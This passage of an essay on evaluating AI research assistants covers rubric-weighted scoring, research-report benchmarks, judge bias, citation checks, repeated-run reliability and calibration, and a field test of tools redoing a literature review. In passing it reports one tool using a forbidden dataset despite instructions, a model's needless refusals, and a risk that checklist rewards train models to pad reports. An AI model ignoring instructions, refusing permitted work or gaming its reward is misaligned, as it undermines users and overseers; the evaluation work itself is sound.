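Answer 2: "The programme may improve memory by about 0.8 points, but the evidence is weak. The result is statistically significant only when the analysis includes Trial C, where 32 people left the exercise group and 8 left the comparison group. That imbalance probably makes exercise look better than it is."

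A short rubric might look like this, with two possible sets of weights:

| Requirement | Type | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the number of people in each trial | Coverage | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Gives each trial's mean difference | Coverage | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Gives a pooled benefit of 0.80 to 0.85 points | Accuracy | 1 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
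| Gives the 95% interval for that benefit | Accuracy | 1 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Names the trials behind every number | Citations | 1 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Explains how dropouts could bias Trial C | Weak evidence | 1 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Notes that significance depends on Trial C | Disagreement | 1 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Presents the benefit as established | Penalty | −1 | −5 | Yes | No |

The score is the sum of the weights of everything the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

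$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}, \qquad m_i = 1 \text{ if met, } 0 \text{ if not}$$

Answer 1 wins 57% (4/7) to 43% (3/7) with equal weights, but Answer 2 wins 67% (12/18) to 22% (4/18) with unequal weights. The second result seems right, because a doctor who read only Answer 1 would be more confident than the trials justify. Only the weights changed between the two results, so a rubric score partly reflects what the rubric's writer considers important.

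### Four tests of research reports

In *DeepSynth-Eval*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) took 96 published surveys, mostly in computer science, and gave models the papers that each survey cites, so the models did not have to search for them. A survey can organise the same papers in several sensible ways, so the prompt specifies some of the structure, such as the categories to use or the columns of a table. Each task has about 200 checklist items drawn from the original survey. An item earns 1 point if the model's report covers it correctly, 0 if the report omits it and −1 if the report gets it wrong.

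The team groups the items and sets a threshold at which a group earns full marks. If a group has ten items and a threshold of eight, a report with nine right and one wrong scores eight points and still earns full marks. This is reasonable for omissions, since no report needs every detail, but less so for false statements.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave systems the abstract of a recent paper and asked them to write its "related work" section, which describes earlier research. The systems had to find the literature themselves on the preprint server arXiv. The main test used 63 papers from April to June 2025, and the team plans new questions every month so that models can't have seen them in training. The benchmark scored reports on seven measures instead of a rubric. One measure, which resembles a checklist, was the share of essential facts from the human-written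 section that also appeared in the system's report.

The ResearchRubrics test has 101 questions written by people, who took some of their ideas from forums and question-and-answer sites. Its 2,593 requirements have weights from −5 to 5, and a weight of 4 or 5 marks something that an adequate answer must contain. Sharma and colleagues call the writers experts, meaning that they had a strong science or engineering background and knew the area, not that they specialized in the topic of each question.

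*DRACO* comes from Perplexity, which sells an AI search service. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from real requests to the company's research tool, removed personal details, and used a model to make the requests more specific and often broader. Twenty-six experts, including doctors and lawyers, then developed 3,934 requirements for 100 tasks, with help from a language model.

| | DeepSynth-Eval | DeepScholar-Bench | ResearchRubrics | DRACO |
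|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by | Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, and a Beijing research centre | Stanford and UC Berkeley | Scale AI, a data company, with several universities | Perplexity |
| Source of tasks | Published surveys | Recent research papers | Questions written by people | User requests |
| Scorer | About 200 checklist items per task, one model judge | Seven measures, mostly from model judges | About 26 weighted requirements per task, three model judges | About 39 weighted requirements per task, one main model judge |
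| Best original result | 35.5% (Qwen3-235B) | 0.309 (OpenAI Deep Research) | 67.7% (Gemini Deep Research) | 70.5% (Perplexity with Claude Opus 4.6) |

Newer models have replaced the ones in the table, and the four scores are not on a common scale. GPT-5.2's low overall score on DeepSynth-Eval, 33.3%, mostly reflects omissions, since 95.3% of the checklist items it mentioned were right. In many tasks it also failed to write out its full final report, and it scored 37.0% on the 59 tasks where it did. All the items come from one survey, so a report could miss many of them and still serve a reader well.

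OpenAI Deep Research's 0.309 on DeepScholar-Bench is a geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of its seven scores, so one very low score can drag it down. The lowest score is usually "document importance", which compares how often other papers cite the report's sources with how often they cite the human author's sources. OpenAI scored 0.124 on it, and every other system scored 0.026 or less. Without this measure, OpenAI's mean would be about 0.36, while a system that Patel and colleagues built from GPT-4.1 and Claude would rise from 0.286 to about 0.51. OpenAI's lead therefore depends on a measure that favors highly cited papers, which is questionable when the task is to describe recent research.

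Perplexity's product came first on Perplexity's own test, which calls for some caution, but two steps in the design work against the company. The team sampled requests where users had reacted badly to Perplexity's earlier answer, and it sent a rubric back for revision whenever Perplexity scored above 90% on the task. The seven systems in the main comparison also rank in the same order if every requirement is weighted equally.

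### How often judges and experts agree

Paying experts to mark every report would be too expensive, so all four tests rely on model judges. There is less evidence that these judges mark as people would than the number of requirements suggests.

| Test | What people and the judge both marked | Number checked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | Whether a report meets a requirement | 303 reports | Macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 |
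| ResearchRubrics | The same, with "partly meets" allowed | 303 reports | Macro F1 of 0.53 to 0.57 |
| DeepScholar-Bench | Which of two texts has the better structure | Apparently 7 pairs | 71% |
| DeepScholar-Bench | Whether a fact is essential | Apparently 12 facts | 83% |
| DeepScholar-Bench | Whether a reference is important | About 132 references | 66% |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the different verdicts, so a judge can't do well on it by always choosing the most common verdict. Sharma and colleagues had nine people mark the reports and found that the best model judge scored at least 12 points below the best agreement between people. Allowing partial credit lowered agreement by almost 20 points, probably because people and models differ on what counts as "partly".

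Patel and colleagues collected more than 300 human annotations, but they combined several people's votes on each item. Their published percentages fit 5 matching verdicts out of 7 on structure and 10 out of 12 on facts. The exact 95% interval for 5 out of 7 runs from 29% to 96%, so the structure comparison establishes very little. The figure for references is more reliable but less encouraging, because chance alone would produce about 50% agreement and the judge missed roughly half of the references that people considered important.

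Zhang, Hu and colleagues validated their judge by having it mark the original surveys, which scored 96.1%. This shows that the judge can find an item in its source text, but not how well it marks a report that paraphrases the item, gets it half right or buries it in a long paragraph. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, was also one of the models tested.

Even a fairly accurate judge compresses the differences between reports. Suppose it passes 90% of the requirements that a report really meets and wrongly passes 20% of those it doesn't. If the true share is $t$, the expected score is

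$$0.9t + 0.2(1 - t)$$

A report that meets 60% of its requirements scores 62%, and one that meets 80% scores 76%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 14. The judge still ranks the two reports correctly if it makes the same kinds of error on both, but it may not if it is more lenient towards one.

Rubric wording also affects agreement. In ResearchRubrics, adding short examples to the requirements raised F1 by one to four points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the requirements lowered it by about 20 points.

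### Length, style and family

Longer reports tend to score higher. In ResearchRubrics, the correlation between length and score was about 0.24 to 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI agents. The judges may be biased toward length, but a longer report also has room to meet more requirements. A tester could check for bias by padding a report with repetition and scoring it again. The longest outputs did not score highest in DRACO, where OpenAI's o3 agent produced about three times as much text as Claude Opus 4.6 and scored eight points lower.

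A rubric probably reduces the influence of length and style if the judge follows it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that on exam answers, cheap judges with a rubric gave the same scores as expensive ones and favoured neither long answers nor answers from their own model family. Without the rubric, scores rose and differed more between judges. However, nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer, and a synthesis of conflicting studies may not have one.

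Judges of research reports don't always follow the rubric. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), 63.5% of the judges' errors came from relying on features outside the rubric, while 7.7% came from mistaking length or tidy formatting for depth. Judges may also be weakest on the requirements that matter most in a synthesis. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) compared the marks GPT-5-mini and people gave to statistical reports. The overall averages differed by only 0.05, but the model gave 0.75 and people gave 0.94 for how well the reports explained the limitations of their data.

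DRACO provides a way to look for family bias, because three judges from different companies marked the same reports.

| System | Marked by GPT-5.2 | Marked by Gemini 3 Pro | Marked by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.7 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 37.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 31.7 | 52.1 | 49.4 |
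| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.9 | 46.7 | 58.7 |

Zhong and colleagues describe the order as stable, which is true of the top four places. But Claude Opus 4.5 is five points behind OpenAI's agent with the Gemini judge and nine points ahead with the Claude judge. Switching from the Gemini judge to the Claude judge adds 10 to 12 points to the two plain Claude models, 5 to Perplexity's Claude-based system and 2 to Gemini's, and takes 3 away from OpenAI's. Family bias would produce this pattern, but shared stylistic preferences could too, and GPT-5.2 doesn't similarly favour OpenAI's agent. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that the size and direction of the bias differ between families, so testers can't apply a standard correction.

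Repeating the marking doesn't reveal such problems. In DRACO's main comparison, scores typically varied by less than half a point across five rounds of marking by the same judge, while changing the judge moved a system's score by 17 to 27 points. Using several judges only partly helps, because larger and more accurate models tend to make the same errors even when they come from different companies, according to research summarised in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

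Judge models can also become unavailable. Anthropic (2026) could no longer use Gemini 3 Pro to mark DRACO, so it used Claude Opus 4.6 and warned in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the scores are not comparable with the original ones. It also fixed a formatting problem that sometimes caused complete reports to be scored as empty because models had omitted the tags marking the start and end.

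This makes the current best score on DRACO hard to state. By June 2026, the leaderboard site Steel.dev listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 77.7%, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The newer Claude Fable 5 was listed lower, at 65.3%. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, ran that test with a newer Gemini judge and completed only 93 of the 100 tasks. The difference is therefore almost no evidence of which model writes better reports. Test builders could keep old reports and have each new judge mark them again, which would at least show how much the scoring has changed.

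### What a judge misses without the papers

A judge given only the report and the rubric can check a claim only if the rubric covers it. Suppose Answer 2 had said that 23 people left the exercise group, when the correct number is 32. It would still meet the rubric's requirement to explain how dropouts could bias Trial C, so it would lose no points. The rubric writer could add the correct number, but nobody can anticipate every false statement in a report of several thousand words. Wu and colleagues' judge for SciDocBench has the same limitation.

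Some rubrics include a general penalty for unsupported claims, and DRACO gives this as an example. A judge needs the papers to apply the penalty properly. Without them, it has to rely on what it learned in training or on how plausible the claim sounds, and plausibility can't show whether a study had 23 dropouts or 32.

Missing text can also make a judge too harsh. When Patel and colleagues checked citations in AI-written reports, they gave the judge the exact passages the system had used. For the human-written sections, the judge had only the titles and abstracts of the cited papers, and it rejected many citations that were probably fine. The team concluded that these scores were too low, so they checked a small sample by hand and estimated that 90% of the human authors' citations supported the text.

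### Three checks on a citation

A citation can fail in three ways, and each needs its own check.

1. Does the cited paper exist? A program can look up the title, authors and identifier in a database. All three should belong to the same paper, since an assistant can attach a real identifier to an invented title.
2. Does the paper support the sentence? A judge or a person has to read the relevant passage.
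3. Do the cited papers fairly represent the literature? Someone has to know what else the report could have cited.

The second check can be strict or lenient. Patel and colleagues count a citation as precise if the paper supports at least one claim in the sentence. They also measure claim coverage, the share of sentences whose claims are all supported by papers cited in that sentence or a neighbouring one. If an assistant writes "The programme improves memory by 2.0 points and prevents falls" and cites only Trial A, which reports the memory result but nothing on falls, the citation still counts as precise. The sentence counts as covered only if a paper cited in a neighbouring sentence supports the claim about falls.

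Citation accuracy percentages can be misleading on their own. In ResearchRubrics, Gemini's agent gave 111 citations with 81% accuracy and Perplexity's gave 31 with 90%. Gemini therefore gave about 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones, compared with 28 and 3 for Perplexity. A reader who won't check any sources should prefer Perplexity's shorter list, though one who plans to check them all might prefer Gemini's.

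A report can pass the first two checks and fail the third, because its conclusion can mislead even when every citation is accurate. Suppose an assistant writes, "A randomised trial found that the programme improves memory by 2.0 points (Trial A)." The trial exists and reports that result. But Trial A is the smallest of the three trials and found the largest effect, and the sentence leaves out Trial B, which is four times as large and found a benefit of only 0.5 points. A reader would expect an effect more than twice the pooled estimate of 0.85.

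High citation support is not evidence that a report reflects the literature. In DeepScholar-Bench, 94.4% of citations from the system that combined GPT-4.1 and Claude supported the text, but its reports included only 15.2% of the references that the judge had labelled important in the human-written section. A report with low coverage could still be fair, because another set of papers might represent the field just as well, and the judge's labels matched people's only 66% of the time.

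Better search would recover only some of the missing facts. When Patel and colleagues gave the same system all the important references, the share of essential facts in its reports rose from 31% to 53%. Nearly half were still missing, which is consistent with DeepSynth-Eval, where models also left out information despite having the right papers.

For a question with numerical results, a tester could check fairness more directly by pooling the results of the studies that the report cites and comparing the pooled result with that of all eligible studies. In the example, the pooled result is 2.0 for the cited studies and 0.85 for all eligible studies. The check needs a complete list of eligible studies, which a finished systematic review provides.

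### Do rubrics reward what is easy to list?

The main argument for rubrics is that a mark comes with a reason. If an answer scores 22%, its author can see that it lost points for ignoring participants who dropped out, and can dispute that verdict. A single grade out of ten doesn't show the author what to dispute. The expert also does the hard thinking once, when writing the rubric, and cheap judges can then apply it to thousands of reports.

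The objection is that a list favours requirements that are easy to write and mark, such as "Gives the number of people in each trial". Readers care about whether an answer "weighs the evidence sensibly", but two judges could easily disagree on that, so rubric writers tend to replace it with several facts. Weights help, but enough small requirements can together outweigh the important ones. Suppose the writer adds nine more facts about the exercise trials, such as the length of each session, at a weight of 1 each, and only Answer 1 includes them. Answer 1 then has 13 points out of 27 and Answer 2 has 12, so Answer 1, which ignores the biased trial, is ahead again.

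Existing rubrics lean towards facts. DRACO has an average of 39.3 requirements per task, of which 20.5 concern factual accuracy and 8.6 concern breadth and depth of analysis. That balance may suit many of Perplexity's users, who also ask about cameras and market sizes. It is more doubtful for evidence synthesis, where the conclusion can be wrong even if all the facts are right.

One remedy is to make a few requirements compulsory, so that an answer missing any of them fails, however many facts it lists. This can change results considerably. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) reports a test of 1,235 legal tasks by the company Harvey, with a median of 56 requirements each. The model met 90.8% of requirements on average but met all of them on only 19.1% of tasks. Demanding every requirement is probably too strict for a literature review, since some will be minor. For the three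 trials, requiring the two points about Trial C would be enough, and Answer 1 would then fail.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest using their checklists as a reward when training models to write reports, which could make the problem worse. Such training would strongly favour mentioning as many checkable items as possible, and a model's score could rise without any improvement in judgement. Keeping some requirements secret would help a little, but a model could still learn that long lists of facts score well.

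A rubric also can't give credit for a good point that its writer didn't think of. For example, removing Trial C barely changes the estimate, from 0.85 to 0.80 points, so the flawed trial affects the certainty of the result much more than its size. That is arguably the most useful thing to say about the three trials, but an answer that included it would get no marks for it under the rubric above. An expert who read the whole answer without knowing who wrote it could reward the point, though at a much higher cost per report.

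## Repeated runs and altered inputs: is the assistant right every time?

Most of the scores so far come from one answer per question. Suppose a reviewer asks for Trial B's sample size and gets 260. A high average score makes that answer likely to be right, but the reviewer can't tell from the score whether the assistant would give 260 again tomorrow, or to a colleague who worded the question differently. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, while reliability also depends on whether the errors always fall on the same questions or could occur on any question.

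### Being right on every run

Two assistants can both average 90% but differ in consistency. One might have a 90% chance of being right each time it answers a question, while the other is always right on nine questions in ten and always wrong on the rest. If a tester asks each question five times, the first assistant gets all five answers right on 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the questions, and the second on 90%.

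Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, uses this measure, called pass^k, for the probability that all $k$ runs succeed. For a test with $N$ questions, where $p_i$ is the chance of a right answer to question $i$ and the runs are independent, it is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k$$

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, so it favours assistants whose results vary between runs. With five runs, it exceeds 99.9% for the first assistant and is 90% for the second.

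For an average accuracy $a$, pass^k can range from $a^k$, if the assistant is equally likely to get each question right, to $a$, if it gets each question either always right or always wrong. One run per question measures only $a$, so it can't distinguish between assistants at these two extremes.

Random errors and repeated errors need different safeguards. If an assistant has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each run, and its errors are independent, a reviewer can ask five times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 99% of the time. If the assistant makes the same mistake on every run, repeating the question doesn't help, and the agreement makes the wrong answer look trustworthy. The reviewer then has to find out which kinds of question the assistant gets wrong and answer those by hand.

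Gupta's results include an example of the first pattern. Agents booked travel successfully in 87.5% of runs, but only 75% of tasks succeeded on both of two runs, so every task that failed once must have succeeded the other time. The same was true of customer support and online shopping. The evidence is thin, because the agents used older models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and the percentages can't come from the five tasks per domain that the paper describes.

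### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. The examples in the last column apply this scheme to a research assistant.

| Dimension | What they measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost the same | Gives 260 for Trial B on every run |
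| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Still gives 260 after a database request fails |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy, whether it separates right answers from wrong ones, and a score that combines the two | Is less confident when it gives 256 |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how much harm follows | Doesn't overwrite the reviewer's data table |

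The researchers tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks. Each model attempted every task five times and received five rewordings of the instructions.

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over those two years. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, which is closer to literature work because the agent has to search the open web. Models that could solve a task often failed on some runs. They tended to choose similar actions across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

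Their measure of consistent outcomes for each task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Over many runs, an assistant with a 90% chance of success on every question would score 0.64, and one with a 99% chance would score 0.96. The measure therefore rises with accuracy even when the remaining errors are just as random. Recent models' low scores are more striking because their higher accuracy should have raised them.

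Rabanser and colleagues argue that only perfect accuracy guarantees reliability, and that below it two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. They prefer the one that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, since its developers can fix those failures or keep the model away from those tasks. That seems right if someone knows which tasks are in the set. A reviewer starting on a new subject usually doesn't, and might be better off with random errors, which at least show up when the question is repeated.

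### Rewording the question

Most models handled technical faults better than rewording. Rabanser and colleagues found that tool failures and altered data formats changed scores little, while sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models. Scores dropped more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a different web search that every later step builds on.

In Gupta's test, success fell from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% with altered ones. Some of the altered versions also added irrelevant details and corrections partway through the task, so the fall overstates the effect of paraphrase alone.

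Rewording an evidence question can easily change its meaning. "How many people were randomised in Trial B?" and "How many people completed Trial B?" sound similar but have different answers, and "How many people were in Trial B?" could mean either. A test that treats all three as equivalent will mark the assistant as inconsistent even when it answered each question correctly. A person should check that every version has the same reference answer.

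### Ten extractions of the same field

The best repeated-run evidence from research papers comes from the UK Health Security Agency. For *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* (2025), Simmons, Evans and colleagues used Llama 3-70B, a 2024 model, to extract data from studies of measures against COVID-19, such as testing and distancing. They ran each of 116 extractions from 16 papers ten times, with identical prompts and almost no deliberate randomness. On average, the largest group of identical answers for an extraction contained 7.1 of the ten.

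They also compared single extractions from a larger set of 24 papers with an earlier human review and judged whether each extraction would be acceptable if a human reviewer had made it.

| Field | Identical answers out of ten | Acceptable extractions |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 9.4 | 90% |
| Objective | 8.6 | 92% |
| Setting | 8.6 | 92% |
| Study period | 6.9 | 54% |
| Participants | 6.1 | 67% |
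| Outcomes | 5.5 | 50% |
| Measures against COVID-19 | 5.2 | 46% |

The fields whose answers varied least between runs were also the most accurate, so disagreement between runs could help a reviewer decide what to check first. But consistent answers can still be wrong. The control group field, for example, applied to only two trials. All ten answers were identical for each trial, yet one of the two extractions contained a major error.

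The figure of 7.1 makes the model look less consistent than it was, because an answer with one word changed counted as different, and longer answers leave more room for such changes. When Simmons and colleagues judged the variation by meaning, they found 69% of it acceptable. Some of the rest would matter in a review, such as when the number of participants changed from run to run. The team also points out that this variation casts doubt on accuracy figures from a single run, including their own.

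### Searches that return different papers

When an assistant searches for its own papers, the search is a second source of variation. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) asked four widely available AI tools for up to 20 papers each. The prompts were either in ordinary language or in Boolean form, which joins keywords with AND, OR and NOT. Kudelka checked whether every paper's identifier worked and its details were right, and compared the results with a librarian's search of three databases.

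Ordinary-language prompts often returned too few papers, and those overlapped little with the librarian's list. Boolean queries produced more complete lists and more records that Kudelka could verify, but the results still changed when the search was repeated. Sixteen runs across eight combinations of tool and prompt, about two for each, are enough to show that results change but too few to measure how much.

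A list can therefore contain only real, correctly described papers and still be an unstable basis for a conclusion. Suppose, for example, that different runs find different exercise trials and that the assistant pools whatever it finds without mistakes.

| Trials found | Pooled benefit in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.85 (0.08 to 1.61) |
| A and B | 0.80 (−0.08 to 1.68) |
| A and C | 1.39 (0.17 to 2.61) |
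| B and C | 0.64 (−0.19 to 1.47) |

If a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each of three trials, it finds all three 73% of the time, and two searches return the same set only 55% of the time. Two colleagues could easily reach different conclusions even if neither sees a false statement. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that different users of an AI tool tended to get different papers, and raises the same concern.

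Screening papers that someone has already found seems much steadier. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 made identical decisions on three runs across five reviews. The experimenters had fixed the models' random seed, the number that determines their random choices. They couldn't fix the seed for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its results barely changed. In one review, the number of papers a person would have to screen ranged from 78 to 82. A yes-or-no decision about a given paper leaves less room for variation than an open search does.

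Aaron Tay explains in a newsletter post about AI search tools that rounding and parallel computation can change a model's output even when its deliberate randomness is turned off, and that a different set of retrieved papers will almost certainly change the answer. A tester can separate the two causes by saving the papers from one search and asking the question several times with those papers supplied, so that any remaining variation comes from the model.

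### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Newer models are still inconsistent on some very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family on the strict measure only if it answers the variants correctly on repeated attempts.

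The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. On the strict measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They also passed every family on the lenient measure, which requires only one success in four attempts, so their failures were not due to a lack of ability.

The errors seem to have been concentrated in certain families. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were unrelated, it would get all eight answers right in two attempts at each of four variants only 78% of the time. The actual figure was higher, even though the test is at least that demanding. These models fall somewhere between the two invented assistants, answering some questions correctly nearly every time and others unreliably.

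For evidence tasks, the result implies that even the best models of late 2026 can score in the high nineties on a single try and still be noticeably inconsistent. It doesn't imply that an assistant will misread one sample size in seven, since the questions were chosen partly because at least one of five earlier models had got them wrong, and none involves a scientific paper. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the most common were misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Judging position and counting matter for reading a graph, which was also the weak point in the biology test of figures and tables, but much less for finding a number in a paragraph. More reasoning time also helped far less with images than with text, so a reviewer has particular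 reason to repeat or check readings from figures.

### When the answer isn't in the papers

Sometimes the only right answer is that the papers don't contain the information. If a reviewer supplies just the abstract of Trial C and asks how many people left the exercise group, the assistant should abstain, because only the full text reports the 32 dropouts. Testers should ask such questions both with and without the passage that answers them, as in the test with invented companies and products.

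The public-health study accepted "data unavailable" as an answer when that was true, and marked an answer wrong if it filled the gap with something from elsewhere in the paper. The model sometimes made this error, giving a manuscript's submission or acceptance date as the study period. It also made the opposite error, returning nothing for seven of 24 study periods that a human reviewer could have extracted.

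Asking for a fixed number of results can also encourage guessing. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* asked several tools for cardiology papers. None invented a reference when asked for up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, 17% of the total, all after the eleventh place in the list. Nine of the ten were on a new, broad topic for which it had to supply 22 papers. Asking for "up to 20 papers" is probably safer than asking for "20 papers".

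Most scoring rules reward guessing, because a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero. Suppose two assistants each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. If the first abstains on the remaining 30 and the second guesses and gets 10 of them right, the second scores 80% and the first 70%, even though the second also gave 20 wrong answers.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with 1 point off per error |
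|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Abstains | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |

The penalty reverses the ranking. In general, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $x$, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

$$\frac{x}{1+x}$$

With a penalty of 1 point, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 3 points, the chance must be above 75%. The tester should choose $x$ by how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a missing one, and state it in the prompt, since an assistant can't adjust to a rule it hasn't been given. When the papers don't contain the answer, abstaining is correct and should earn the full point.

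Models differ greatly in when they refuse to answer, as Claude Sonnet 4's many needless refusals in that test showed. How well such caution suits a reviewer depends on whether someone will look up the missing answers.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

An assistant could also answer everything and say how sure it is. This helps if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Here are invented results for 200 answers:

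| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 5 |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 |

This assistant is overconfident at every confidence level. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the share of answers at each level, is 7.5 points. This average is called the expected calibration error.

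The assistant's confidence is still useful for deciding which answers to check. Of the 48 wrong answers, 38 are in the two lower rows, so a reviewer who checks only those 100 answers finds 79% of the errors with half the work. Separating right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and an assistant can be well calibrated without it. If an assistant gave its overall accuracy, 76%, as its confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer couldn't use its confidence to decide what to check.

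Recent models have improved more at calibration than at discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Newer models, especially Claude models, gave ratings closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, however, they were generally no better than older models at telling which tasks they had failed, and a few were worse. Most models could raise their accuracy somewhat on GAIA by withholding the answers they were least sure of, but most gained nothing from doing this on τ-bench.

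Wrong reference answers make a model look overconfident, because its confident correct answers are marked wrong. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and calibration looked noticeably better when Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. Calibration figures for evidence synthesis would need the same check, because many of its reference answers are debatable.

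### Does consistency differ by level?

Nobody seems to have measured consistency across the four levels of evidence task. The public-health study comes closest, and its answers about study design and setting were more consistent than those about outcomes and participants. But all of these are fields from single papers, and the more consistent ones also tend to have shorter answers. On GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, some models became less consistent as tasks got harder and others became more consistent, partly because a model that nearly always fails is very consistent.

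Accuracy and consistency therefore have to be reported together. The simplest way is to ask each question several times and give the shares that the assistant always, sometimes and never gets right. Suppose that extraction and synthesis both average 70%, and that the "sometimes" questions come out right half the time:

| | Always right | Sometimes right | Never right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
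| Extraction | 65% | 10% | 25% | 70% |
| Synthesis | 45% | 50% | 5% | 70% |

Repeating the question would help a reviewer with this assistant's synthesis but hardly at all with its extraction.

In a suitable test, the assistant might answer each question five times unchanged and once in each of five checked rewordings, with the papers supplied. With 100 questions at each of the four levels, that makes 4,000 answers. Extra runs don't replace extra questions, since ten answers to one question reveal little about performance on others. Markers should compare conclusions and numbers instead of exact text. Marking some answers twice would also help show how much of the variation comes from the judge.

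Testing several versions of each question is useful even for finding out which questions are hard. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on school science questions in 32 versions, which differed in wording, option order and number of worked examples. On a scale where 1 means that a question's measured difficulty doesn't depend on the version, a single version scored at most 0.65 for any model. By the standard formula for averaging, reaching 0.9 would take about five versions for a model at 0.65 and more for the others.

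For questions that require sources, the tester should also record which papers the assistant cites each time. *When AI Cannot Reproduce Itself* uses the term "citation drift" for references that change, vanish or turn out to be invented when equivalent prompts are repeated over a conversation. An assistant might conclude on every run that the exercise programme "may improve memory", but cite Trial B on one run and only the small Trial A on the next. A test that marks only the conclusion would score both answers the same.

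## Whole reviews and tools in use: evidence from the field

In a real review, each task depends on the ones before it. A team can compare only the papers its search finds, and can weigh them properly only if it understands each one. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested six AI tools on the whole review process in July and August 2026 and compared the results with a previously published human review.

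That review concerns the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. It covers 102 articles that use the exact phrase. The reviewers judged that 84 mention the plume only in passing and 18 discuss it substantially, either as their subject or as an integral part of their argument.

Three of the tools were the deep-research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Two others, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5), were coding agents that can use the browser on a researcher's own computer. The sixth was Google's NotebookLM, which answers from uploaded documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

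### Finding the articles

Five tools searched for articles containing the phrase. The team excluded NotebookLM's search because it had used the review's own public dataset, despite an instruction not to. The two coding agents also repeated the search with a university library login.

| Tool | Articles found, of 102 | With library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | Not tested |
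| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 | Not tested |

Together the five tools found 57 articles without the extra login test. Gemini reported finding 35 but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. All 42 articles that Codex reported belonged to the review, but it missed another 60, and a researcher could not have discovered this by checking the 42.

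Most of the difference between the coding agents came from access. Codex found nearly three times as many articles as Claude Code before login, but only three more afterwards. For example, the American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests. Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before login, while Codex, which the site did not block, found eight.

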